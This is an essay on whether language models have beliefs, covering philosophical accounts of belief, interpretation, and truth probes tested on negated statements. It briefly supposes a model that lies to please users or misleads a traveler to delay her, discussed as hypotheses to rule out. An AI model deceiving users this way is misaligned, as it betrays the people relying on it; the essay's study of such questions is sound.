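A system can clearly represent a bridge as closed without believing that it is closed. A person can represent the bridge as closed while imagining it, hoping for it or wondering about it, and an assistant writing a story about a flood has to keep track of the bridge being closed in the story. On the representationalist account, whether such a state is a belief depends on its role, which includes guiding action.

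Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on this point inconclusive. In favor of belief, they cite software-writing agents, which divide a task into steps, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. This behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But an agent's goals usually come from the user's instructions, and most sessions begin without memory of earlier ones. Small changes in wording can also change a model's behavior considerably, which they think may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a representation of the closure leads to a detour under one wording of a request but not under another, it may not play the role of a belief.

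They offer two possible replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs (see "Which system holds the belief"). The other is that a model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve that goal. The inconsistency would then be a sign of lying. This could be true of some models, but without independent evidence of what the model believes, someone could explain away any inconsistency by calling it a lie.

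Representations can also guide behavior without being beliefs. In 1978, the philosopher Stephen Stich described what he called subdoxastic states, meaning states below the level of belief. English speakers notice immediately that something is wrong with "the keys to the cabinet is lost". One common explanation is that their brains encode rules of grammar, most of which they could not state. Stich held that, unlike beliefs, the states encoding these rules are outside people's awareness and largely cut off from general inference. Suppose a student believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, a linguist is wrong. If she also believes that the rule holds, she will tend to conclude that the linguist is wrong. If her language system merely encodes the rule, she will not draw this conclusion, even though she follows the rule when she speaks.

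Language models have states that look very similar. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made the model worse at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects. The information had been affecting what the model did, and training had presumably selected it for that purpose. But if it only helps choose verb forms, it would be odd to call it a belief that the subject is plural.

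Othello-GPT's board representation has the same limitation. The model only predicts moves, so it has no general inference in which the representation could play a part. Othello-GPT is therefore a poor example of a model having beliefs, although it is still the best example in this literature of a model representing something.

The corresponding test for the assistant is whether it can use information about the closure for purposes other than the one for which it was introduced. If that information is a belief, the assistant should be able to combine it with other information it has, such as the height of a delivery van or the time a school finishes.

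Evidence from larger models is mixed. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers who traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts, and that it used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. Subdoxastic states lack this kind of sharing. Other researchers found that models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" often failed when asked about it in the form "B is A". Information that a model can retrieve in only one direction is partly unavailable for inference. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither result settles how well current models share information.

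### The argument from next-token prediction

For skeptics who hold that a system trained only to predict text cannot believe anything, this evidence is beside the point. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a well-known argument for their view. It concerns the "bare-bones" model, meaning the weights and the computation they perform, without the software that turns them into a chatbot. Its steps are roughly these:

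1. A bare-bones model only estimates which tokens are likely to follow a text.
2. Nothing in this task, or in the mechanisms that perform it, can be sensitive to whether a statement is true.
3. Only a system that can distinguish truth from falsehood has beliefs in the full sense.
4. Therefore, a bare-bones model does not have beliefs in the full sense.

Shanahan supports the second step with examples. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a reader, the first is a fact about the world, the second a fact about a story and the third just the words of a song. The model performs the same operation each time. Shanahan adds that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing which country is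 south of Rwanda.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use a related argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* to reach a different conclusion. They hold that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. To defend this, they argue that every stage of training teaches models to predict tokens, so any beliefs the models have must be about statistical correlations between tokens. They imagine asking a woman named Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes there and says so. They argue that a language model asked the same question has no memories about Jackson Heights, only information about which tokens occur together.

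This version depends on the unstated premise that a system can have beliefs only about what its training rewarded it for predicting. Levinstein and Herrmann argue against a similar assumption in Shanahan's second step. An investor who cares only about profit can still have beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make a profit. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text. Someone predicting the next line of a physics textbook will do better if they can solve the problem on the page.

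A small experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe shows how the same training objective can lead to different methods. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. At first the model memorized its training examples, so it answered those correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, which placed the numbers on a circle and added them by moving around it, and it did well on new problems too. The objective was to predict the correct token throughout, so knowing the objective alone would not tell anyone whether the model was recalling answers or calculating them.

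*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that "next-token predictor" is already a higher-level description than the most basic one, which is that the model multiplies and adds numbers. People use the phrase because it helps explain why the model does these particular calculations. If that justifies moving up one level of description, it may also justify moving up another.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model's internal code cannot distinguish "bat" the animal from "bat" the piece of sports equipment, because the token has the same number in both cases. This is true of the list of numbers that the model starts with. But the layers then take the surrounding words into account, as with "Orleans" after "New", so the two uses of "bat" can end up with quite different activations. If the text gives no clue which sense is right, a human reader cannot tell either.

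The argument therefore does not show that language models cannot have beliefs. It does give a reason for caution in treating correct answers as evidence of belief, since a model can sometimes produce them from memory or by a shortcut. Levinstein and Herrmann say that not every task favors forming beliefs, and that whether language models have them is largely an empirical question. Shanahan's three examples also suggest that if a model has beliefs, some internal difference should separate "Neil Armstrong" from "the Shire", even though both are likely continuations.

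### Contact with the world

Shanahan's other reason for doubt, which does not depend on the training objective, is that a bare-bones model has nothing outside its text to check its statements against. A person who is unsure which country lies south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask somebody. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the view that models are "just" next-token predictors and explains that his claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word belongs first of all to situations such as one person asking whether a pot is full of water and another walking over, looking inside and acting on what they find. A simple chatbot cannot do this, but he thinks the word needs fewer qualifications as developers give models images, web searches, the ability to run programs, and eventually robot bodies.

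His point concerns the evidence line of the bridge schema. An assistant without a search tool can respond to a notice that the traveler pastes in, but it cannot find out whether the bridge has reopened, as an assistant connected to live traffic data or a roadside camera can. The connection helps only if the incoming data changes the assistant's internal state and that state then changes the routes it suggests. Many assistants now have such tools, so the objection applies to fewer systems than it did in 2022.

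Other critics make the stronger claim that internal states produced only by text could not be about bridges at all. Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages people send along it. They argue that when one islander describes a catapult she has invented, the octopus cannot understand what a catapult is.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they doubt that the claim holds in general. Bridges cause people to write about them, and models learn from what people write, so there is a causal chain from bridges to activations. Representation also doesn't always require that the thing represented cause the state. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, although the storm doesn't cause the reading and both result from a fall in air pressure. They also suggest that a capable enough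 system could form hypotheses about what produces the text it receives, much as scientists form hypotheses about particles they cannot see.

They cite an experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues as support. The researchers trained models to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a process that moved between hidden states. The models received only the symbols, but their activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. This shows that learning to predict a sequence can lead a model to represent the process that produced it. However, the hidden process was artificial and had fixed rules, so the result does not show that chatbots do the same for roads and bridges.

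Researchers could test this by giving the assistant a notice that the bridge is closed, and then good evidence that the notice is a hoax. A state that represents only what the notice says should stay the same, because the notice hasn't changed, while a state that represents the bridge should change, along with the assistant's routes.

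## Belief as what best explains behavior

According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs that the best rational interpretation of its behavior assigns to it. If attributing a belief explains enough of what a system does, the system has that belief, whatever is going on inside it. Functionalists, by contrast, require an internal state with the right role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place interpretationism close to narrow dispositionalism, which also leaves out experience and internal structure. The two views differ mostly in emphasis. Interpretationists start with a whole set of beliefs and desires that would make sense of the behavior, and assign any single belief only as part of that set.

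### Interpreting a stranger

The philosopher Donald Davidson developed the view by imagining an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The speaker utters the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. Perhaps the sentence means that it is raining, and the speaker believes this. Or perhaps it means that the sun is shining, and the speaker strangely believes that the sun shines whenever it rains. What people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe, and at the start the interpreter knows neither. Davidson concluded that the interpreter has to work out both together from everything the speaker says and does. He also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what a speaker believes.

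The interpreter starts with a principle of charity. In Davidson's version, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and chooses meanings for the speaker's words that fit this assumption. The interpreter can attribute mistakes later, but an interpretation on which most of the speaker's beliefs are false is probably wrong.

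David Lewis proposed a different version of charity in 1974. His interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that the speaker ought to have, given the speaker's life history. These are roughly the ones the interpreter would have had with the same evidence and upbringing. Suppose the Mill Road assistant has seen only an outdated notice that the bridge is closed. Davidson's interpreter may attribute a false belief as an understandable exception, whereas Lewis's should attribute it from the start, because anyone who relied on that notice would believe the same.

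Lewis's version seems better suited to a system that gets most of its evidence from text of mixed quality. But it is hard to say what a person ought to believe, or want, after reading trillions of words and doing nothing else. "Four proposed standards, beginning with accuracy" considers whether charity gives a reason to expect a model's beliefs to be mostly true.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism concentrates on prediction. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies it to chatbots. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do:

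- From the physical stance, one works out what the laws of physics imply about its parts. Nobody could do this for the hardware running a language model.
- From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designers intended. This predicts that the Mill Road assistant will give a suitable reply, but not which one.
- From the intentional stance, one gives it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and assumes that it will act rationally on them. If it has read the closure notice and wants to help, it should recommend a detour.

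Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behavior reliably and in detail, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The patterns in the behavior are there whether or not anyone notices them, so his view doesn't make belief a matter of opinion.

Frankish tested this on ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model. He asked where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where a Balzac fan named Sally should go to see the town where he had his wedding. The answers were all consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there.

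Frankish's test is weaker evidence about stored beliefs than it seems. The model still had its first answer in its context window when it produced the others, so the later answers are good evidence that it could draw consequences from a sentence in its context. In another trial, it said that the wedding was in Paris. To find out whether the model had a stable belief from training, Frankish would have had to ask each question in a new conversation.

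Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend interpretationism about language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of the geological data includes them. Similarly, if the best theory of an assistant's behavior includes a belief that the bridge is closed, the assistant really has that belief, even if no separate part of it represents the bridge. According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman judge theories by a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. Roughly, a theory does well if its predictions often come true, are specific, and are easy to work out. Whether a model has beliefs then depends on whether a theory that attributes them does better than the alternatives.

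### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite two distinctions that the philosopher William Child drew in 1994. The first concerns what makes something a belief. Constitutive interpretationists say that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. Non-constitutive interpretationists make the weaker claim that a system has a belief if and only if it is interpretable as having it. A functionalist could accept the weaker claim if only systems with the right internal states ever behaved like believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the weaker version because they only want to know whether artificial systems can have beliefs.

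Child's other distinction makes more difference to which systems count as believers. According to pure interpretationism, being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it. When a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on, we can easily interpret it as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees and believing that the room is too cold, so a pure interpretationist may have to say that it has both the desire and the belief.

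Supplemented interpretationism adds a further condition, which for Dennett is that the beliefs and desires must explain the system better than a description of it as a physical object or an artifact does. The thermostat fails this condition, because "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything it does. Dennett allowed that treating a thermostat as a very simple believer can be useful, but warned against giving its beliefs too much content. A thermostat cannot distinguish a room from anything else that is cold, so if we treat it as a believer, it believes only that something is too something, not that the room is too cold.

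Frankish argues that language models meet Dennett's condition. He asks us to imagine a model trained on a language we do not understand. We could predict that its replies would be appropriate, but we could not predict what they would be without knowing what the questions meant and treating the replies as answers.

But Dennett's condition doesn't exclude Block's lookup-table machine. Predicting the machine's next reply from its design would require its impossibly long list of conversations, so the only practical method would be to attribute Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it. To exclude the machine, an interpretationist must add a condition on how it produces its replies, which brings the view closer to functionalism.

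### One sentence, several interpretations

Any behavior fits more than one combination of beliefs and desires. When the Mill Road assistant outputs "The Mill Road bridge is closed", at least four interpretations fit:

| Interpretation | What the assistant believes | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The bridge is closed | The traveler to know this |
| Delaying | The bridge is open | The traveler to be late |
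| Playing the chat game | The bridge is closed | To give a suitable reply |
| Continuing text | "Closed" is a likely word here | To continue the text plausibly |

More observations help, but they can't exclude every strange interpretation, because someone can always adjust the desires attributed to the assistant to fit its behavior. If the assistant that supposedly wants to delay the traveler gives good directions, someone can say that it wants to gain her trust first. Charity counts against such interpretations, since the assistant has no apparent reason to want the traveler to be late. So do the standards that Berger and Dung report, because an interpretation that needs adjusting after each new answer predicts very little in advance.

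The hypothesis that the assistant wants to produce a plausible continuation of the text has a different problem, which is that it fits almost any output, because many replies would be plausible. To predict that the assistant will name the bridge in French, or move a bus trip to another route, we would have to attribute to it detailed beliefs about which words follow which in every situation. Frankish considers such a "next-word-prediction game" and concludes that these attributions would be much too fine-grained to be useful. Making them would amount to taking the design stance. His argument is strong for chatbots but weaker for base models, which often continue a page of misinformation with more misinformation.

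### Savage's theorem

Decision theorists have studied a similar problem mathematically. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences are coherent enough, they determine both the probabilities it assigns to events and the numerical values, or utilities, it assigns to outcomes.

In Savage's framework, an act is anything that leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. Suppose an agent can rank every pair of acts, and that its rankings satisfy certain conditions. One is that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Another is that when two acts have the same outcome in some state, that shared outcome makes no difference to which act it prefers. Savage proved that the agent then ranks acts as if by expected utility, which for finitely many states is:

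U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Here f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s, u(f(s)) is the utility of that outcome, and P(s) is the probability of the state. With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. The theorem also shows that only one P fits the agent's preferences, and that u is fixed except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. An interpretationist can take P to be the agent's credences.

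The uniqueness of P depends on strong assumptions. The agent must have preferences among all acts, including many that nobody could offer it. Researchers see only a limited number of its choices. The states must also be very finely divisible, for example by combining them with the results of many coin tosses. Otherwise, several slightly different probabilities may fit the same preferences.

The most troublesome assumption is that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose the direct route wastes 10 minutes if the bridge is closed, and the detour wastes 20 minutes if it is open. An assistant with a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is closed, which minds every wasted minute equally, expects these losses:

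- Direct route: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Detour: 0.2 × 20 = 4

It recommends the detour. Now suppose that its credence is only 0.5, but that it counts a wasted minute as 1.6 when the bridge is closed and as 0.4 when it is open:

- Direct route: 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 8
- Detour: 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4

The results are the same, and would be for any other route, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.5 × 1.6, and 0.2 × 1 equals 0.5 × 0.4. No set of choices could distinguish an assistant that is fairly sure the bridge is closed from one that thinks the chances are even but minds a wasted minute four times as much when the bridge is closed as when it is open. Savage's result picks out the first only on the assumption that a wasted minute counts equally whether the bridge is open or closed.

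This assumption is reasonable for a traveler in a hurry but less safe for a language model. If the people who ranked answers during posttraining complained more about closed roads than about needless detours, training could have made the model cautious about closures without raising its credence that a road is closed. "Use in reasoning and action" describes an experiment that tries to predict a model's choices from a single inferred credence.

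Savage also starts with a list of acts and outcomes. To apply his theorem, an interpreter must first decide whether the assistant is choosing routes for a traveler or words for a text. The informing and text-continuing interpretations differ on this choice, so the theorem cannot be used to decide between them. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly think that measuring belief in language models shares much with measurement in decision theory, but that the differences call for changes in method.

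### Frankish's chat game

Frankish agrees that chatbots have beliefs, possibly millions of them, but thinks they have only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively. A cooperative reply follows the rules of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice: it is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse.

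Frankish compares a chatbot to a chess computer. The easiest way to predict the computer's moves is to assume that it wants to play chess and has beliefs about the position. There is no reason to assume that it also enjoys winning or wants to pass the time. Likewise, he argues, there is no reason to assume that a chatbot wants to inform or warn anyone. People want to do so because they are social creatures with needs, and a language model has no needs that telling someone about a closed bridge would serve. He describes chatbots as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any desires. If he is right, a chatbot doesn't assert or advise anything. When it says "The Mill Road bridge is closed", it is making a move in a game, so if the bridge is open, it has made a bad move but hasn't lied.

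Frankish's argument from needs is not very convincing. Playing the chat game doesn't serve any need of the model's either, yet he is willing to attribute a desire to play it because that predicts the model's replies. By the same standard, a desire to inform the traveler should count if it improves the predictions. His better argument is that attributing this further desire adds nothing, since the desire to play the chat game already explains every reply.

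To decide between these interpretations, we need cases where giving a suitable reply is different from making sure that the traveler knows. Suppose the assistant can send text messages, and its software reports that a warning about the bridge was not delivered. If the assistant wants the traveler to know, it should try another way to reach her, or mention the bridge when she next asks about lunch. If it is only playing a chat game, it has no reason to do either, because it already made its move by sending the warning. Or suppose that, in the middle of a flood story, the traveler mentions that she is leaving for the station. An assistant that wants her to arrive should interrupt the story to tell her about the real closure, while one that only follows the rules of the session may continue the story. Continuing would favor Frankish's interpretation, especially if it happened often.

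Frankish anticipates the objection that people might just be playing the chat game too. He replies that people's speech is connected to a great deal of nonverbal behavior, which we can only explain by attributing more desires to them. This distinguishes people well from the text-only chatbots he had in mind, but less sharply from the many assistants that now book tickets, edit files and send messages. If an assistant rebooks a traveler who will miss her train, a desire to get her to her destination is a simpler explanation than a desire to play a chat game extended to cover using tools well, with rules about when to rebook travelers.

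A more radical version changes the beliefs as well, suggesting that the assistant may believe only that the sentence "The Mill Road bridge is closed" is useful for making good replies. Frankish suspects that this interpretation would predict the same replies as the ordinary one. If so, he would treat the two as different descriptions of the same pattern. He compares a chatbot's beliefs to what Dennett called opinions, which are attitudes to sentences. Dennett had remembered the sentence about Balzac's marriage from a Chekhov play and would have bet on it in a quiz, but Frankish chose it for his test because it guided little else in Dennett's life. An assistant that also reroutes a delivery van does more than reply, so the belief about the bridge seems the simpler one to attribute to it.

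### New names

Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald offer a different argument that language models have beliefs and desires. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), they begin by defending the opposite view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on information without believing anything. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to Shakespeare because a chain of causes connects it to the sentence's author.

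Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences, which may seem to be a problem for bibliotechnism, can inherit their meaning. They describe a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps has never been written before, but still means something. Its words get their meaning from earlier texts, and its structure comes from the original sentence.

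Newly coined names are harder to explain. Suppose the traveler asks the assistant to work out three new walking routes to the station and name them. It calls one "the Heron Loop" and goes on to compare it with the others by name. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. "The Heron Loop" refers to that route.
2. No earlier text used the name for that route, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training data.
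3. If the assistant has beliefs, desires and intentions, there is a simple explanation, which is that it intended the name to refer to the route.
4. On interpretationism, being a good explanation of behavior is what it takes for such states to exist, so the example is evidence that the assistant has them.

Critics can reject the first step. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models have the intentions that meaning requires, would say the assistant's new name doesn't refer to anything. Or critics can look for another source of reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's outputs can refer because of the intentions behind its design, so the model needs no intentions of its own. The traveler's intentions may also help, since she asked for the names and will use them.

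If one assistant invented a name for a route and another started using it, with no person reading along, the explanation would no longer involve the traveler, though it would still involve the designers. New names are therefore some evidence for interpretationists, but using a name consistently seems more important than inventing it. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, and they do not claim that language models are conscious or intelligent.

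### Quasi-belief

Someone who rejects interpretationism may still want to describe a model's behavior in terms of beliefs. David Chalmers suggests the term "quasi-belief" for this. A system has a quasi-belief that p if an appropriate scheme for interpreting behavior would interpret it as believing that p. Interpretationists use the same condition to define belief itself, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He defines quasi-desires in the same way.

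The notion of quasi-belief lets people who disagree about real belief work on the same practical questions. A functionalist, an interpretationist and someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can all ask whether the assistant quasi-believes that the bridge is closed, and use the answer to predict its routes. Saying that a model has quasi-beliefs leaves open whether it also has real beliefs, though the term is easy to misuse as a denial that it does.

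People can still deny that models have quasi-beliefs. Berger and Dung interpret the "stochastic parrots" view, that models only repeat patterns in text, as one such denial, because its proponents consider it misleading to describe models' outputs in terms of beliefs. Others point to how inconsistent models can be. Chalmers answers that a model can have many quasi-beliefs as long as its behavior has a consistent core, and lack them on subjects where its answers are too unstable. This seems right, and it means that researchers have to check each subject separately.

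Researchers who attribute quasi-beliefs can postpone the question of real belief, but they must still choose between interpretations. The definition of quasi-belief relies on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, and different schemes may give different results. Under the informing and chat-game interpretations, the assistant quasi-believes that the bridge is closed, while under the delaying interpretation it quasi-believes that the bridge is open. A researcher who reports a quasi-belief therefore needs evidence about what the assistant quasi-desires, such as whether it also misleads travelers when the truth would delay them more.

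## Four proposed standards, beginning with accuracy

Researchers who want to know what a model believes have mostly not waited for philosophers to agree on what belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose article appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2025, observe that different groups build probes without a shared idea of what they are looking for. They propose four standards for judging whether an internal state of a model is like a belief:

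- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the states for different statements fit together logically and probabilistically, and rewording a statement makes little difference.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the state works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, in producing its output.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief. The use standard comes from the common idea that beliefs guide action. Accuracy and coherence matter because beliefs should help explain why models do well at so many tasks. Uniformity mostly benefits researchers, who could hardly study a state if they had to read it differently for every subject, even if the model used it all the time.

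Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief, such as dispositionalism, don't require such an internal state. But they would think it much less useful to talk about a model's beliefs if researchers found nothing in the model that met the standards. "What a test must rule out before it detects belief" describes a study that applies all four standards.

### Reasons for looking inside

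With people, economists can measure a credence by paying for it. Under one common scheme, the Brier score, someone who reports a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Suppose a traveler's credence that the Mill Road bridge is closed is 0.8. Her expected payments are:

- If she reports 0.8: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = $0.84
- If she reports 1: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = $0.80
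- If she reports 0.5: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 = $0.75

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a person who is paid according to her score does best by reporting her real credence, whatever it is. Like bets, these rules don't help elicit a language model's credences, because the model cannot collect the money. This is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking for beliefs inside the model.

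Another of their reasons, that models' behavior is too limited to reveal much, has become less convincing. By 2026, developers were using models as agents on software tasks that take a skilled person hours, and each step of such a task is evidence of what the agent believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines models' decisions when screening for kidney disease, playing the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It concludes that, at least in such settings, attributing beliefs helps predict what highly capable models do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether the beliefs that models report match their decisions, a test that doesn't require paying them.

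Other reasons to examine a model's internals still hold. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its answer on anything in its context window, including how a question is worded, so even a clever prompt can't reveal what the model believes independently of the conversation. Long agent tasks add more such context, and an agent's choices depend on its goals as well as its beliefs. Internal evidence is therefore still useful, but as a check on behavioral evidence and no longer as a substitute for it.

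### Why beliefs should be mostly true

If an assistant plans hundreds of good routes through a city, the obvious explanation is that it has true beliefs about the roads. Suppose a researcher then finds an internal state that supposedly records which roads are open but is right no more often than a coin toss. Something else must be producing the good routes, so there is little point in calling this state a belief.

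True beliefs could also help a model predict text. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give the example of a text containing the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth." The next sentence is fairly likely to describe this as an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" the text is more likely to go on to other planets.

The accuracy standard depends on the kind of belief. If the model believes or disbelieves statements outright, most of its beliefs on the test questions should be true. If it has credences, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding some questions that the model couldn't answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A measured credence of 0.99 on such a question would be a bad sign, even though it has a 50% chance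 of being on the right side.

Researchers must know the answer to a test question and have good reason to expect that the model knows it too. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts with topics such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and moves on to monetary policy later. For the Mill Road assistant, the location of Paris is a suitable question, but whether the bridge closed ten minutes ago is suitable only if the assistant has some source of news about it. Otherwise, a wrong answer would show only that nobody had told it.

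These conditions exclude many of the questions people most want to ask. Researchers can't confidently label statements like "most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins" or "humans have free will" as true or false, so they can't use them to test accuracy. They have to test a probe on settled questions and hope that it also works on open ones.

### The deceived believer

False beliefs are still beliefs. Suppose the traveler and the assistant both read a forged official notice that the Mill Road bridge is closed. The traveler reasonably believes that the bridge is closed. If the assistant responds to the notice just as she does, it seems unfair to count the error against it. Developers choose a model's training text, so they could in principle deceive it on a much larger scale by filling that text with falsehoods, like the demon in Descartes's *Meditations* who deceives the thinker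 about everything. A standard that asked only for reasonable beliefs, given the model's evidence, would avoid this objection.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this alternative is philosophically attractive, but they prefer accuracy for two practical reasons. First, it is much easier to check whether a statement is true than whether a model trained on most of the good text on the internet ought to believe it. Second, true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones do. The traveler, for example, is late because she reasonably believes the forged notice. They concede that reasonableness may be the better standard for a model trained on specially selected or artificial text, whose beliefs could be largely false.

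This reply works if accuracy is a way of finding beliefs, but not if it is part of what belief is. As Herrmann and Levinstein propose, a researcher can identify a state using questions that an ordinary model should get right, then use the same state to look for the model's mistakes. *Social Priors* (2026) took a similar approach. It fitted a truth direction to the model Qwen3-32B and kept that direction fixed while training copies of the model, each to treat one of four descriptions of the world as true and the other three as false. Negating claims from a copy's own description lowered their scores on the truth direction, and negating claims from the descriptions it had learned to reject raised them. This happened in all 12 cases that could be tested.

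So the direction matched what each copy had learned, even though the copies had learned incompatible things and most of them must have been wrong. We would expect this if the state records beliefs, both true and false, but also if it records which claims a copy has learned to state. The experiment therefore supports the order of work more than any particular interpretation of the direction.

### Supervised probes and the negation test

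Azaria and Mitchell built one of the first truth probes for language models and trained it only for accuracy. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true, and made most of them from tables of facts. For example, they used a table of chemical elements to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then swapped in a number from another row to make the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the probe, a small neural network, on a language model's activations for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning facts about particular animals or companies.

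At each model's best layer, the probes averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7b, two small models of the time. When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT-6.7b a few labeled examples and asked it whether statements were true, it was right only 54% of the time. They took this as evidence that the model had some internal notion of truth that its answers did not reveal. But the probes classified about 70% of OPT-6.7b's own sentences as true, when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell noted that the probes might be classifying any plausible sentence as true.

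Almost none of the statements Azaria and Mitchell used contained the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Depending on the layer, the rebuilt probes classified 81% to 83% of plain scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would give about 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes, adding the plain versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to between 53% and 60%.

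The second result is more damaging because the new probes were trained on examples of negation. However, the 550 negated statements were mixed with more than 16,000 plain ones, so a probe could do well in training while almost ignoring the negated ones.

### A probe for familiar pairings

An imaginary probe shows how accuracy can fall below chance. Suppose that the probe doesn't detect truth at all, only whether the two names in a sentence often appear together in text. It classifies a sentence as true if they do. A researcher tests it on 100 plain statements, half of them true, and on the negation of each:

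| Example | Number of statements | Names often paired? | Probe's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is in Libya | 50 | Yes | True | True |
| Tripoli is in Peru | 50 | No | False | False |
| Tripoli is not in Libya | 50 | Yes | True | False |
| Tripoli is not in Peru | 50 | No | False | True |

The probe scores 100% on the plain statements and 0% on the negated ones. Its overall accuracy is 100 out of 200, or 50%, the same as a coin toss, even though it detects a real feature every time. In plain statements, that feature happens to coincide with truth.

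In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on plain statements about where cities are and tested them on negated ones. In some of the model's early layers, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements but ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds.

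Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already offered an explanation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = m + t·g + t·n·s

where m is the average activation for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction s does so in plain statements but points the other way in negated ones.

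In plain statements, true and false differ along g + s, and a probe trained only on these will point roughly that way. In negated statements, they differ along g − s, so how well the probe separates them depends on the product (g + s)·(g − s), which equals |g|² − |s|². If g is longer than s, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it can't separate them, and if s is longer, it gets them backward. This fits what Poulis and colleagues measured. In an early layer where the probes got negated statements backward, s accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. Five layers later they were about equal, and in the middle layers g accounted for more.

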